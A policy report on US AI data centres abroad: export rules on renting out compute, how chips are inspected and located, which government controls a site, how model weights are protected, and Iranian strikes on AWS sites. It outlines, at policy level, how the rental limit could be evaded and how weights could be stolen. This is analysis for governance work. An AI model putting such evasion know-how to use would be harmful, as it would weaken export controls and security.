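Renting American chips in another country has been a much simpler way for Chinese companies to use them. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that no one could legally ship to China.

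The November rule restricts this by regulating the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. In export law, being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. Anyone who already owns the chips also needs a licence before starting to rent them to such companies on that scale. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

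"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, which need roughly 1 MW. This limit is strict, because 760 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run at which the diffusion rule would have controlled the weights. A European neocloud that rents out 100 MW could break this limit by letting a Chinese customer use a little over 1% of its capacity.

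Data centres that were already renting out more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may lose access to future chips. Morrison Foerster call some of the government's claims about these older arrangements "contestable", understandably, since BIS had said for years that renting out compute was not an export. A court could have to decide how much of the rule applies to chips delivered before it existed.

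The limit applies to each data centre or group of *linked* data centres, which share resources and workloads over a network. A customer might therefore avoid it by renting just under the limit from each of 20 unrelated companies, for a total of about 15,000 H100s. With low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, the customer could in principle train one model across all of them, completing 10^26 operations in about three months plus any time lost to the method's inefficiency. BIS might argue that the shared run links the sites, but the owners might not know about each other. Training across that many sites is inefficient, so this approach is more useful for inference and small experiments than for frontier training.

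Chips sent to data centres inside the United States are probably another gap, because the licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. A foreign host could reasonably ask why its data centres need a licence for a Chinese customer when an American competitor may not need one.

### Checking customers, sites and chips

The November rule relies mainly on customer checks, which require chip sellers and data centres to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This takes very little work for a long-standing customer such as Microsoft, but checking a new company with investors in several countries can take weeks and still miss a hidden owner. Sellers also have a reason not to check too closely, because they earn money from the sale. A small reseller also loses less than Nvidia if it gets caught.

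Inspections are more reliable because someone sees the chips. An inspector can check a random sample instead of counting them all. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is about 1 − 0.95^*n*, so a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance. If only 1% are missing, the inspector has to check 299 for the same chance, which is still a day or two of work, even at a site with 100,000 chips. The hard parts are getting into a building in another country, having enough inspectors and making sure that the owner hasn't borrowed chips for the visit. The host government has to cooperate, and it may not want American officials in a data centre that runs its public services.

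*Location verification* could check chips between inspections. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. If the signals travel at the speed of light in optical fibre, a reply within 15 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out mainland China. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer without copying the key.

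Internet connections are indirect and often slow, so a chip may fail the location test even when it is where it should be. In northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border, the test could tell the two countries apart only if the server were very close to the chip. The test also does not show who is using the chip, so it does not address remote rental. The extra cost per chip should be small if the hardware already has a secure key, but chips without one would need other checks. Foreign buyers may also worry that a system for locating chips could one day be used to switch them off.

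Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software that can verify a chip's location, but a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips that are exported. The official summary of the November rule includes no such requirement. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to chips, including rental. This would put restrictions like those in the November rule on firmer legal ground.

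### Fixed tiers, bilateral deals or an agreement with allies

Close allies such as Norway and Canada could import chips freely under the diffusion rule and can do so now. For them, the choice of system matters mainly because it affects how easily the United States could later restrict their imports. It matters much more for the Gulf, South-East Asia and the European countries that the diffusion rule left out of this group.

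Fixed tiers are predictable, and a country can see what it would need to do to move up. But the caps go out of date quickly. A cap of 50,000 H100s for three years may have looked generous for a small country in January 2025, but New Carlisle alone now has more than ten times the power those chips would need. Tiers also group together countries with very different risks, and BIS would have had to keep revising them.

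Bilateral deals are more flexible than a general rule and let the United States ask for something in return. The UAE agreed to invest in American data centres and cut its AI ties with China, neither of which a general rule could have secured. But the United States loses much of that leverage once the chips arrive. Companies can also never be sure whether a country received good terms because its data centres are secure or because its government was useful in a war. Freifeld quotes a former Commerce Department official as saying that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration about licences for companies like G42. Skipping that debate speeds up construction, but it also removes a chance for officials to notice problems.

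An agreement with allies would take longest to negotiate but could reduce smuggling the most. American inspectors can't watch every port, but Malaysia and Singapore already have customs officers and police at theirs. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. If governments shared shipping records and agreed on the same customer checks, a shell company rejected in Singapore could not simply try again in Thailand. Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that chip factories depend on, so a chip maker would find a shared system harder to escape than a purely American one.

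Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a coalition of democracies, partly because they think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide AI accidents. They propose faster approval for investment between allies, joint research on AI security and common standards for reporting incidents. These measures would build trust, but members would still have to agree on who may buy chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not democracies, so a coalition limited to democracies would exclude the partner that builds fastest. A looser coalition could admit the UAE on published conditions, such as regular inspections and limits on Chinese customers, and offer Saudi Arabia the same terms.

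Allies would probably want a guarantee of future chip supply in return for doing more of the enforcement. The United States published the November rule on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday, before the public could comment. A host country that spends billions on power lines for a data centre needs to know it can still get new chips four years later, and no current arrangement guarantees that.

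## Who controls a data centre on foreign soil?

Control is split between the host government and the United States. The host has power over the building, its electricity and its staff. The United States has power over the American companies that own or use the chips, and over whether the site can replace those chips. A host can shut a data centre down in minutes, but it needs American suppliers to keep one at the frontier for long.

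### What the host government can do

Under the *territorial principle* of international law, a government has authority over what happens on its soil. Most of its powers over a data centre are routine. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host can tax the operator, require it to work with local partners and make it keep certain data in the country. It can also send inspectors, or pass a law that reserves part of the capacity for domestic users.

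The host country's quickest way to control a site is through its electricity supply. Ireland, Alberta and British Columbia already limit new grid connections, and in a shortage a grid operator can order large customers to use less. A one-gigawatt site would waste about $150 million in fixed costs for each week without power, based on Epoch AI's cost figures.

A host may also demand information. Brookings warns that even close allies may have laws that compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. At a site that serves customers, the host would mostly be demanding the customers' data, but at a training site it could demand the model weights. An operator can hand over only what it can read, so a developer has good reason to keep the encryption keys to itself.

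Seizing the data centre is the most drastic step a host government could take and, in an allied country, the least likely. Police could take over the building in an afternoon, and the chips would probably keep working for a while. But the host would have no American customers, spare parts or new chips, and other foreign investors would be scared off. Norway would also risk retaliation against its sovereign wealth fund, which holds many American shares.

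### What the United States can do

The *nationality principle* lets a government regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The United States could therefore order an American cloud company to keep records of who uses its chips in Norway, or to stop serving a particular customer. The United States has no such direct authority over the British-Norwegian venture that will run the Narvik building, but it can give orders to Microsoft, the main customer. Nscale would probably cooperate because it needs American chips and has sites in West Virginia and Texas.

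The best-known American law of this kind is the CLOUD Act of 2018. Its text, codified in the U.S. Code as *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, covers customer data within a provider's "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee that French public-sector data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. Heise's *Not sovereign* and PPC Land report that Carniaux said under oath that he could not.

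The CLOUD Act is less important for training than for ordinary cloud services. It covers data disclosure and gives the American government no power to run a foreign site or stop a training run. If the developer is American, a court can directly order it to produce its records, wherever the chips are. The law matters more at a site like Sines, where Microsoft will serve European customers who may not want American officials to see their files.

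A company can also face an American order to disclose data and a host-country law that forbids it. CLOUD Act agreements remove this conflict for certain requests about serious crime. The Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists agreements with Britain and Australia, as well as talks with the EU that resumed in 2023. CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* describes the two completed agreements as relatively easy. According to the Department of Justice, the agreements permit companies to comply with the other country's orders but create no new obligations for them.

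Under its agreement, Britain sent 20,142 requests to American providers between October 2022 and October 2024, according to Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026). Nearly all were to intercept communications rather than obtain stored data. Canada has been negotiating its own agreement since March 2022. The paper recommends ending the talks because an agreement could let American authorities obtain Canadians' data under standards that the Canadian constitution would not allow.

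The American government is now defending the CLOUD Act more actively. In a memo of 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the law by 19 December, according to EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026), relaying a Reuters report. France and the EU are considering protections against foreign demands for data.

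The United States' other main source of control is the supply of chips and software. It can stop a site from getting new chips by refusing export licences, though the effect takes years to build up. Restricting software works faster. An American developer can take minutes to cut off access to a model it runs remotely, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that even a model in a local data centre falls behind if its developer stops supplying updates.

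### A review of 775 data centres outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how much foreign computing the United States could reach through data-centre operators. In 2024 they searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool, then ordinary searches where the tool found nothing clear. After checking every entry by hand, they had 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity because chip counts are public for few projects.

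American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, they operated 27% of the projects and 56% of the value. The rest of the total value breaks down as follows:

| Operator | Share of value outside the United States |
|---|---|
| American | 48% |
| Company from the host country, excluding China | 11% |
| Chinese | 5% |
| Other foreign company | Close to 0% |
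| Not identified | 36% |

Most of the remaining 52% has no identified operator. If all the unidentified operators were American, the American share would be 84%. If they had the same mix of nationalities as the known operators, it would be 75%. Many of these projects were still at the planning stage and may not have chosen an operator.

Richardson and colleagues combine their 48% with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

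0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

On this calculation, the American government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's capacity, or 80% of its AI capacity. But the calculation mixes existing capacity with money for projects that companies may never build. The data also stops in the third quarter of 2024, before the launch of Stargate UAE and Stargate Norway, and misses much of what China has built.

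The definition of an operator is also broad enough to include companies that provide cloud services from a site as well as those that run the building, so Narvik might count as American-operated because of Microsoft. But a legal claim is weaker than control. If Norwegian and American courts gave Microsoft opposite orders, the Norwegian police could reach the staff at the site.

The United States has to rely mainly on chips for influence over the 52% without a known American operator. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs, and American companies had some role, often as suppliers, in 93% of AI projects by value. Supplying chips gives the United States influence over the next purchase but much less over chips already in place. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identified American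 or Chinese operator. If those countries could one day buy good enough chips elsewhere, the United States would have to persuade their governments instead.

The review also qualifies the idea that building at home gives a country control. Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value, but this seems slightly too high because it counts Chinese companies in China as foreign. Counting them as domestic puts the foreign share at about 49% and the domestic share at about 15%, so the foreign share is still more than three times as large.

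### How the bargain changes over time

Economists use the term *obsolescing bargain* for a common pattern in mining and oil. A company can demand good terms before it invests, because it could go elsewhere. Once it has dug the mine, the company can't move it, so the host country can raise taxes or change the rules.

Data centres follow this pattern only in part, because chips lose their value much faster than a mine does. Take Epoch AI's $38 billion one-gigawatt site, where servers and networking account for $26 billion. Suppose that equipment loses all its value evenly over four years, while the rest keeps its value:

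| Stage | Company's property at the site | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $0 | Company |
| Opening day | $38 billion | Host |
| Two years later | $25 billion | Host, but less so |
| Four years later | $12 billion | Company and chip supplier |
| After new chips arrive | $38 billion | Host |

The host's position is strongest just after a delivery of chips and weakest just before the next one. A host that breaks its promises in the first year may keep $38 billion of property, but four years later it has an old data centre that no American company wants to refit. Operators can reduce these swings by replacing a quarter of the chips each year, which gives both sides a constant reason to keep their promises.

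Hosts have sunk costs too. A power line lasts for decades, and if the customer leaves after four years, the public may have to pay the rest of its cost. A host can protect itself by making the developer pay for the line upfront or guarantee a minimum electricity bill.

But while power is scarce, a site with a grid connection should be able to find another tenant. At Narvik, OpenAI never signed and Microsoft took the capacity. This limits what a single company can demand, but it protects the host less against the American government, which can withhold chips from all the tenants at once. The host's alternative would then be Chinese chips, if it could get enough of them.

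### Comparisons with Taiwan and OPEC

Brookings compares the risk of depending on foreign data centres with that of depending on Taiwan's chip factories, but calls the analogy imperfect. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, whereas all countries other than the United States and China combined have only about 11% of AI compute, based on 2025 figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, or 18% on Epoch AI's estimate for chips delivered since 2022. An American data centre takes about two years to replace. A leading chip factory takes longer, and its engineers' skills are even harder to reproduce.

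Taiwan also has leverage that a data-centre host lacks, because Taiwanese companies own the factories and know how to run them. At a hosted site, the American company usually has the chips and the expertise, while the host contributes land and electricity, which many countries have.

Brookings argues that if important training clusters were concentrated in one foreign region, the United States might have to make additional security commitments to protect them. This would change little for Norway, which the United States already has to defend as a NATO ally. In the Gulf, such a commitment could draw American forces into a conflict over a commercial asset.

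Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer to compare hosts with OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a country or bloc real leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. An interruption would hurt immediately because computing time, unlike oil, cannot be stored for an emergency.

The long-term damage would be smaller. If the world's AI compute doubles every year, losing 5% of it sets the total back by about 27 days. A developer growing at the same rate would lose a year's growth if half its compute were in the host country. A host's leverage therefore depends more on how much one developer relies on it than on its share of the world total.

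Withholding compute also costs a host more than withholding oil costs an exporter, because oil left in the ground can be sold later and unused computing time cannot. Cutting oil exports raises the price of the exporter's remaining sales, whereas any rise in the price of compute benefits owners of chips in other countries. Hosts would have to act together to have much effect, and each would gain by keeping its data centres running while the others shut theirs down. Threatening to withhold compute is most useful for winning a specific concession from a company that cannot move its computing elsewhere.

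### What hosts gain and what they fear

Building a data centre employs many people for a few years, but running one takes far fewer. Stargate UAE needed thousands of builders. Brookings says American communities object to data centres partly because they create few jobs, and Meta's Dutch project drew the same complaint.

Tax revenue could be worth more, especially if AI shifts income from workers to companies, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest it might. How much the host collects depends on what the developer's local subsidiary charges its American parent. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, all of it deductible, and the host taxes profits at 20%. If the subsidiary charges cost plus 5%, it earns $425 million and the host gets $85 million. If it charges $12 billion, which SemiAnalysis considers a conservative market rent, the host gets $700 million.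 A host that wants predictable revenue might do better to tax electricity or property, which are much easier to measure.

The main fear is that the American government or an American company could cut off a service the host country depends on. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* calls this "AI coercion" and compares it to Elon Musk's power to affect the war in Ukraine by switching Starlink coverage on and off. Hosting the data centre reduces this risk because the country can keep the building and its power running. But this does not help if a foreign company controls the models and the people who maintain them.

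Some allies are already looking for alternatives. On 30 October 2026, Canada and the EU announced plans for a digital trade agreement, investment in digital infrastructure and closer cooperation on regulation (Scott, 2026, *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*). Their *Joint Statement* (2026) gives "reducing shared vulnerabilities" as one purpose.

In June the European Commission had also proposed a cloud law with four levels of sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) says that American companies can't meet its standards for sensitive government work because of the CLOUD Act. The law would do little to stop an American developer from training its own models in Finland, since that need not involve European government data. But it could make the site less valuable if the developer hoped to serve government customers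 from it later.

The EU's terms for outsiders are demanding too. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) presents them as if the United States had imposed them on Canada. Canada would have to keep its cloud market open and limit any policy of buying Canadian, and the EU could suspend the deal. In return, Canadian companies could compete for sensitive government contracts in the EU, but only if they kept their data centres, data and staff there. A Canadian government that moved away from the United States to gain independence would still have to accept foreign rules.

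### Whether a foreign-owned site is "sovereign compute"

Governments usually use *sovereign compute* to mean computing capacity that they can govern and rely on without another country's permission. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run and change a system.

By that standard, a foreign-owned site is partly sovereign at best. Norway has jurisdiction over Narvik, and a Norwegian company part-owns the operator. But Microsoft will decide what the chips it rents do, and Norway can't make those chips or update Microsoft's models. Public money does not necessarily change this. Canada has committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, yet American cloud companies operate key facilities, according to Just Security.

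Local ownership gives a host country more control over a data centre. A French public bank and a French developer are among the backers of the Fouju site, so France should have more say over how it is used. However, the site will still need foreign chips, and its Emirati and American investors will also have views on its use.

Almost no country can be completely independent of foreign suppliers, but a government can work out which services would have to continue if those suppliers left. Running hospital software and a few openly available models takes far less compute than frontier training. A tenth of Narvik's planned 230 MW would power roughly 16,000 H100s, which is plenty for many public services and researchers. To keep these services running, the government would need its own copies of the models, staff who can run them and a legal right to the chips.

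### Can allied forces train models on shared systems?

No general arrangement lets allied forces train military AI on American government supercomputers, a gap that Sofi (2026) criticises in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*. AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States whose second part, Pillar II, covers technologies such as AI, quantum computing and undersea drones. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers into a platform for AI research. All 24 organisations in its first agreements were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the order launching it contained only a vague sentence about possible cooperation with foreign partners.

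Sofi sees three alternatives for the allies, all of them inadequate. They can build their own supercomputers, as Britain plans to by 2027. They can buy commercial services, as Australia is doing with a top-secret cloud from Amazon that is also due in 2027. Or they can ask for access to American machines case by case, with no agreed rules.

Sofi overstates how rare the computing power is by saying that the necessary scale exists almost exclusively in Department of Energy laboratories. An exascale supercomputer performs at least 10^18 operations per second, usually with precise 64-bit numbers. About 15,000 H100 chips could do that in theory, and about 500 would be enough with the 8-bit numbers common in AI training. Commercial sites are much larger than this. Allied forces lack a secure place to use such chips with secret data, and cleared staff to run it. Australia and the United States do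 not recognise each other's security clearances, so researchers need vetting twice.

Part of Sofi's complaint is also out of date. In June 2026 Japan became the first foreign partner in Genesis, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Each country plans to spend $500 million over five years, and eleven joint teams will use both American supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku. The projects are civilian, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and the money depends on future budgets. Still, the deal shows that the American government can choose to share its supercomputers with an ally.

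AUKUS is moving ahead with AI weapons and sensors. In May 2026, it announced its first signature project under Pillar II, AI-enabled equipment for undersea drones, with deliveries from 2027, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*. Someone has to train and update the models this equipment needs.

Sofi proposes giving allies the same research agreements that American companies use. The allies would get advance approval for agreed priorities, and Congress would be told about large allocations. A model trained on Australian submarine data would stay under Australian control, with technical barriers against American access. The Strategist, an Australian defence website, has published an alternative proposal to connect the three countries' classified clouds so they could share data and develop models together.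 This approach would depend less on a single American programme, and each country could keep its most sensitive data at home. A commercial training site in Norway or Australia could provide some of the chips for either plan, but only in a separate, secure section.

### What a hosting agreement could contain

Signed texts cover parts of what a host and the United States would need to agree on:

| Term | What it would settle | Closest signed text |
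|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Whether the host keeps getting chips, services and updates | No formal guarantee yet, according to Just Security |
| Limits on seizure | When the host may take over a site, and what it must pay | General investment treaties |
| Reserved share | How much capacity the host gets, and at what price | None specific to American sites; a France–UAE framework covers a 1 GW site in France for the UAE |
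| Access to data | Which government can demand data | CLOUD Act agreements with Britain and Australia |
| Dispute settlement | Who decides, and how quickly | Some trade and investment treaties |
| Safety and incidents | Who must report an accident, and to whom | Proposals only |

The France–UAE framework of February 2025 also provides for *virtual data embassies*, which would give one country's data special legal protection in the other. Estonia and Luxembourg signed a similar agreement in 2017 that gives Estonian government servers in Luxembourg protections like an embassy's. An ally could offer the same for model weights, though it might hesitate to give a private company the immunity it gives a foreign state.

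Existing protection against seizure varies with the host country and the owner's nationality. The United States' trade agreement with South Korea lets investors take a government to international arbitration, but its agreement with Australia does not. Because Nscale is British, an American treaty might not protect its property in Norway, even if the chips were for Microsoft.

Arbitration is also slow. A case can take years, and by then the chips would be nearly worthless. A hosting agreement would need a panel that could make a temporary ruling within weeks, and a rule that the site keeps running in the meantime.

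The price a host pays for a reserved share of computing capacity matters more than the size of the share. The owner loses almost nothing if the host pays the market rate for 10% of the capacity, but loses 10% of its revenue if the host gets that share free. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, giving it away would cut the site's value by about 17%, roughly three times as much as a one-year delay would. A reasonable compromise would give the host the right to buy a fixed share at the price other large customers pay, with priority access to it in an emergency.

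A guarantee of future chips would be the hardest term for the American government to give, because it would have to promise not to use one of its strongest tools. A later president or Congress might also break the promise. A limited guarantee is more realistic. The United States could commit to approving replacement chips for a site as long as the site passes inspections and keeps to agreed limits on customers. In return, and on the same conditions, the host could commit to supply power and not to interfere with the site.

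Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest common incident reporting and mutual recognition of safety tests, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in every country. But if a training run split between Texas and Norway produced a dangerous model, both sites would have a copy, and an order from one government would stop only half the run. Ordinary investment treaties never had to solve this problem. The agreement would need to name officials in each country who can order a pause, and require both sites to obey an order from either country until the two governments have talked.

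## How well can overseas sites be protected from theft and attack?

A well-run site in Norway or Canada can probably be about as secure against theft as one in the United States. But no available safeguard fully protects model weights from a capable host government that can access the machines. Every data centre in the Gulf is also within range of Iranian missiles.

### What an attacker could want

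Model weights are usually the most valuable thing to steal. Three months of training at a one-gigawatt site cost about $2.1 billion at Epoch AI's prices, yet the resulting model may fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copies the weights can run the model, remove its safety training or build on it. The owner may never notice the theft, because it still has the original.

Training code, data recipes and the results of failed experiments take up even less space. They can help a rival with its next models as well as the current one, and an employee can take some of them by memorizing them.

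Chips are harder to steal in bulk. Brookings notes that chips such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is harder to move. For most smugglers, buying chips through a shell company is probably simpler than stealing them from a guarded building.

An attacker may also want to interrupt training or tamper with it. Secretly altering the training data or software could make a model misbehave in particular situations, and this tampering might take much longer to discover than physical damage such as a fire.

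Sites that only serve users mostly hold the weights of released models, while development sites also hold unreleased models, training code and research results. Brookings puts inference for research in the same category as training, so Narvik would count as a development site if it generated attempts used to train a new model. A lost training site is also hard to replace, because a large run needs one big block of chips and few companies have one free. A cloud company that loses a site can spread its customers over several others.

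### How a thief could get in

Insiders have the easiest access. If each of 100,000 chips needs one repair a year, technicians would handle about 270 a day. *Securing the Stack* (American Security Project, 2026) cites industry surveys that found insider breaches five times as frequent as outside ones. More frequent breaches aren't necessarily more severe, but a developer can't rely on perimeter security alone.

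Network attacks depend much less on location, since a hacker can work from another continent. Chinese hackers had access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years, according to the American Security Project. They spent ten months inside the network of one small-town utility in Massachusetts. They apparently aimed to disrupt services in a war over Taiwan rather than to steal models, but data centres depend on the same utilities.

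Supply chains are also much the same everywhere. American companies buy circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment from China, and a compromised part would be as dangerous in Texas as in Norway.

Of the security risks, the threat from the host country's intelligence service varies most with location. Beyond the lawful demands any host government can make, the service can recruit local technicians, tap cables and enter the building. Norway has little reason to risk its alliance with the United States by stealing an American model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe Gulf governments' ties to China as uncomfortably close, so model weights stolen in the Gulf might end up in China.

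### RAND's security levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of protection. Each level should probably stop attackers up to a certain strength:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
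| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

SL3 already requires a developer to keep few copies of the weights, limit who can reach them, and watch for disloyal staff. SL5 requires completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware that lets people use a model without reading its weights. In 2024 RAND thought reaching SL5 would take years of development and probably require help from national security agencies.

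Limiting a site's outgoing bandwidth works well only for jobs that send out little data. At 100 megabits per second, copying a 2 TB model with a trillion weights takes at least 44 hours, long enough for someone to notice. Reinforcement learning can work within that limit, because the same link can send home a million attempts in under an hour. But a site that shares a training run through DiLoCo, a method in which sites exchange updates only occasionally, needs about 32 gigabits per second. At that speed, a thief could send out the whole model in eight minutes and hide the transfer among similar traffic.

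An overseas site is easiest to isolate if it hosts a whole training run. The data could arrive on drives, and almost nothing would have to leave until the run ended. But all the weights and methods would then be in one foreign building. Splitting the run across sites would not make the methods any safer, because each site needs a full copy of the model.

### When the host is not fully trusted

*Confidential computing* keeps data encrypted except inside protected parts of the hardware. It works roughly like this:

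1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them abroad and keeps the key.
2. The machine at the site sends a signed report that identifies its hardware and software.
3. The developer checks the report and, if it matches what it expected, releases the key.
4. The hardware decrypts the weights internally, so the site's administrators cannot simply copy them.

Nvidia has offered confidential computing since the H100. It protects well against a curious administrator and against open seizure. If police take over the building, the developer can refuse to release the key again, which leaves the host with the chips and a file it can't read.

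Secret tampering is a bigger problem, because the host can physically access the machine. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by monitoring the connection between the processor and its memory. The stolen keys could also make an unprotected Nvidia system look protected. Chip makers can fix particular weaknesses, but a state agency would have far more money and time than those researchers. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout would avoid the problem but is far too slow for training.

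American-controlled staffing makes such tampering harder. Vetted employees could work in pairs, escort local contractors and inspect machines after repairs. At Narvik, Microsoft would need the British-Norwegian operator to agree to these measures. Staffing protects better against a disloyal contractor than against a determined state, because American staff would still depend on local police, power workers and firefighters, and a host government can refuse visas or arrest people.

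The safest option is to keep the most valuable weights at home. A foreign site could still serve released models, test ideas on small models and generate synthetic data. It could not train the newest model or generate training attempts for it, so the developer would lose much of the site's benefit for frontier work. That loss seems acceptable in the Gulf but probably too large in Norway, where the host has much less reason to steal the weights. American developers have not needed a licence to send weights abroad since November 2026, so the choice is mostly theirs.

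### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Banks, other businesses and government bodies lost services. These were ordinary cloud sites, with no public sign that anyone trained frontier models there.

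A commercial data centre can evidently become a target because of one customer. Iran said it hit the AWS site in Bahrain to learn what part such centres played in supporting its enemies' military and intelligence work. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military uses AWS, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

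AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that back each other up. The strikes took out two of the UAE region's three zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Most backup plans had assumed that only one zone would fail, as in a local fire or power cut. Customers were responsible for any copies outside the region.

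AWS had classed the damaged sites as "hard down" by early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July. Iran then hit two data centres in Bahrain, at Askar on 18 and 21 July and at Zallaq on 24 July, according to a conflict monitor cited by ICT Business. Independent satellite images showed damage at both.

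In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still offline. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service. The July attacks make it hard to say how much of the loss in Bahrain came from the March drone. In the UAE, though, the March drones alone seem to have disabled a zone for more than six months.

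### Threats to Stargate UAE

Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42, as "legitimate targets" in spring 2026, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Soon afterwards, the Guard released a video threatening Stargate UAE with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) took the threat seriously because Iran had already hit commercial data centres.

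The Straits Times reports that the campus is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. There are no reports of a strike on the campus, and G42 finished the first two buildings in December. But *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the planned 5 GW, had not signed a lease by September. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a June forum thought major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Companies can stay in the region and still put off signing long contracts.

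Emirati officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling systems, The Straits Times reports. They may also put some buildings underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. These measures would help most against a few drones, but Brookings doubts they can reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap ones or protect the power supply outside the site.

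Cooling limits how much of a site an owner can hide. A one-gigawatt site must release more than a gigawatt of heat, so even an underground site needs large cooling equipment on the surface or a lot of water. An attacker can shut down the chips by hitting that equipment or a transformer. The damage would cost the owner less than losing the chips, but large transformers can take years to replace.

### What war does to the finances

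Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two war scenarios for a 100 MW Emirati site, which in peacetime would be worth 3.5% more than an American one:

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding IT | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital costs | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

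In the long-war scenario, the UAE would rank sixth of the ten countries in the model. With Epoch AI's construction costs, about half the loss in each scenario comes from delay, and the rest comes from insurance and more expensive construction.

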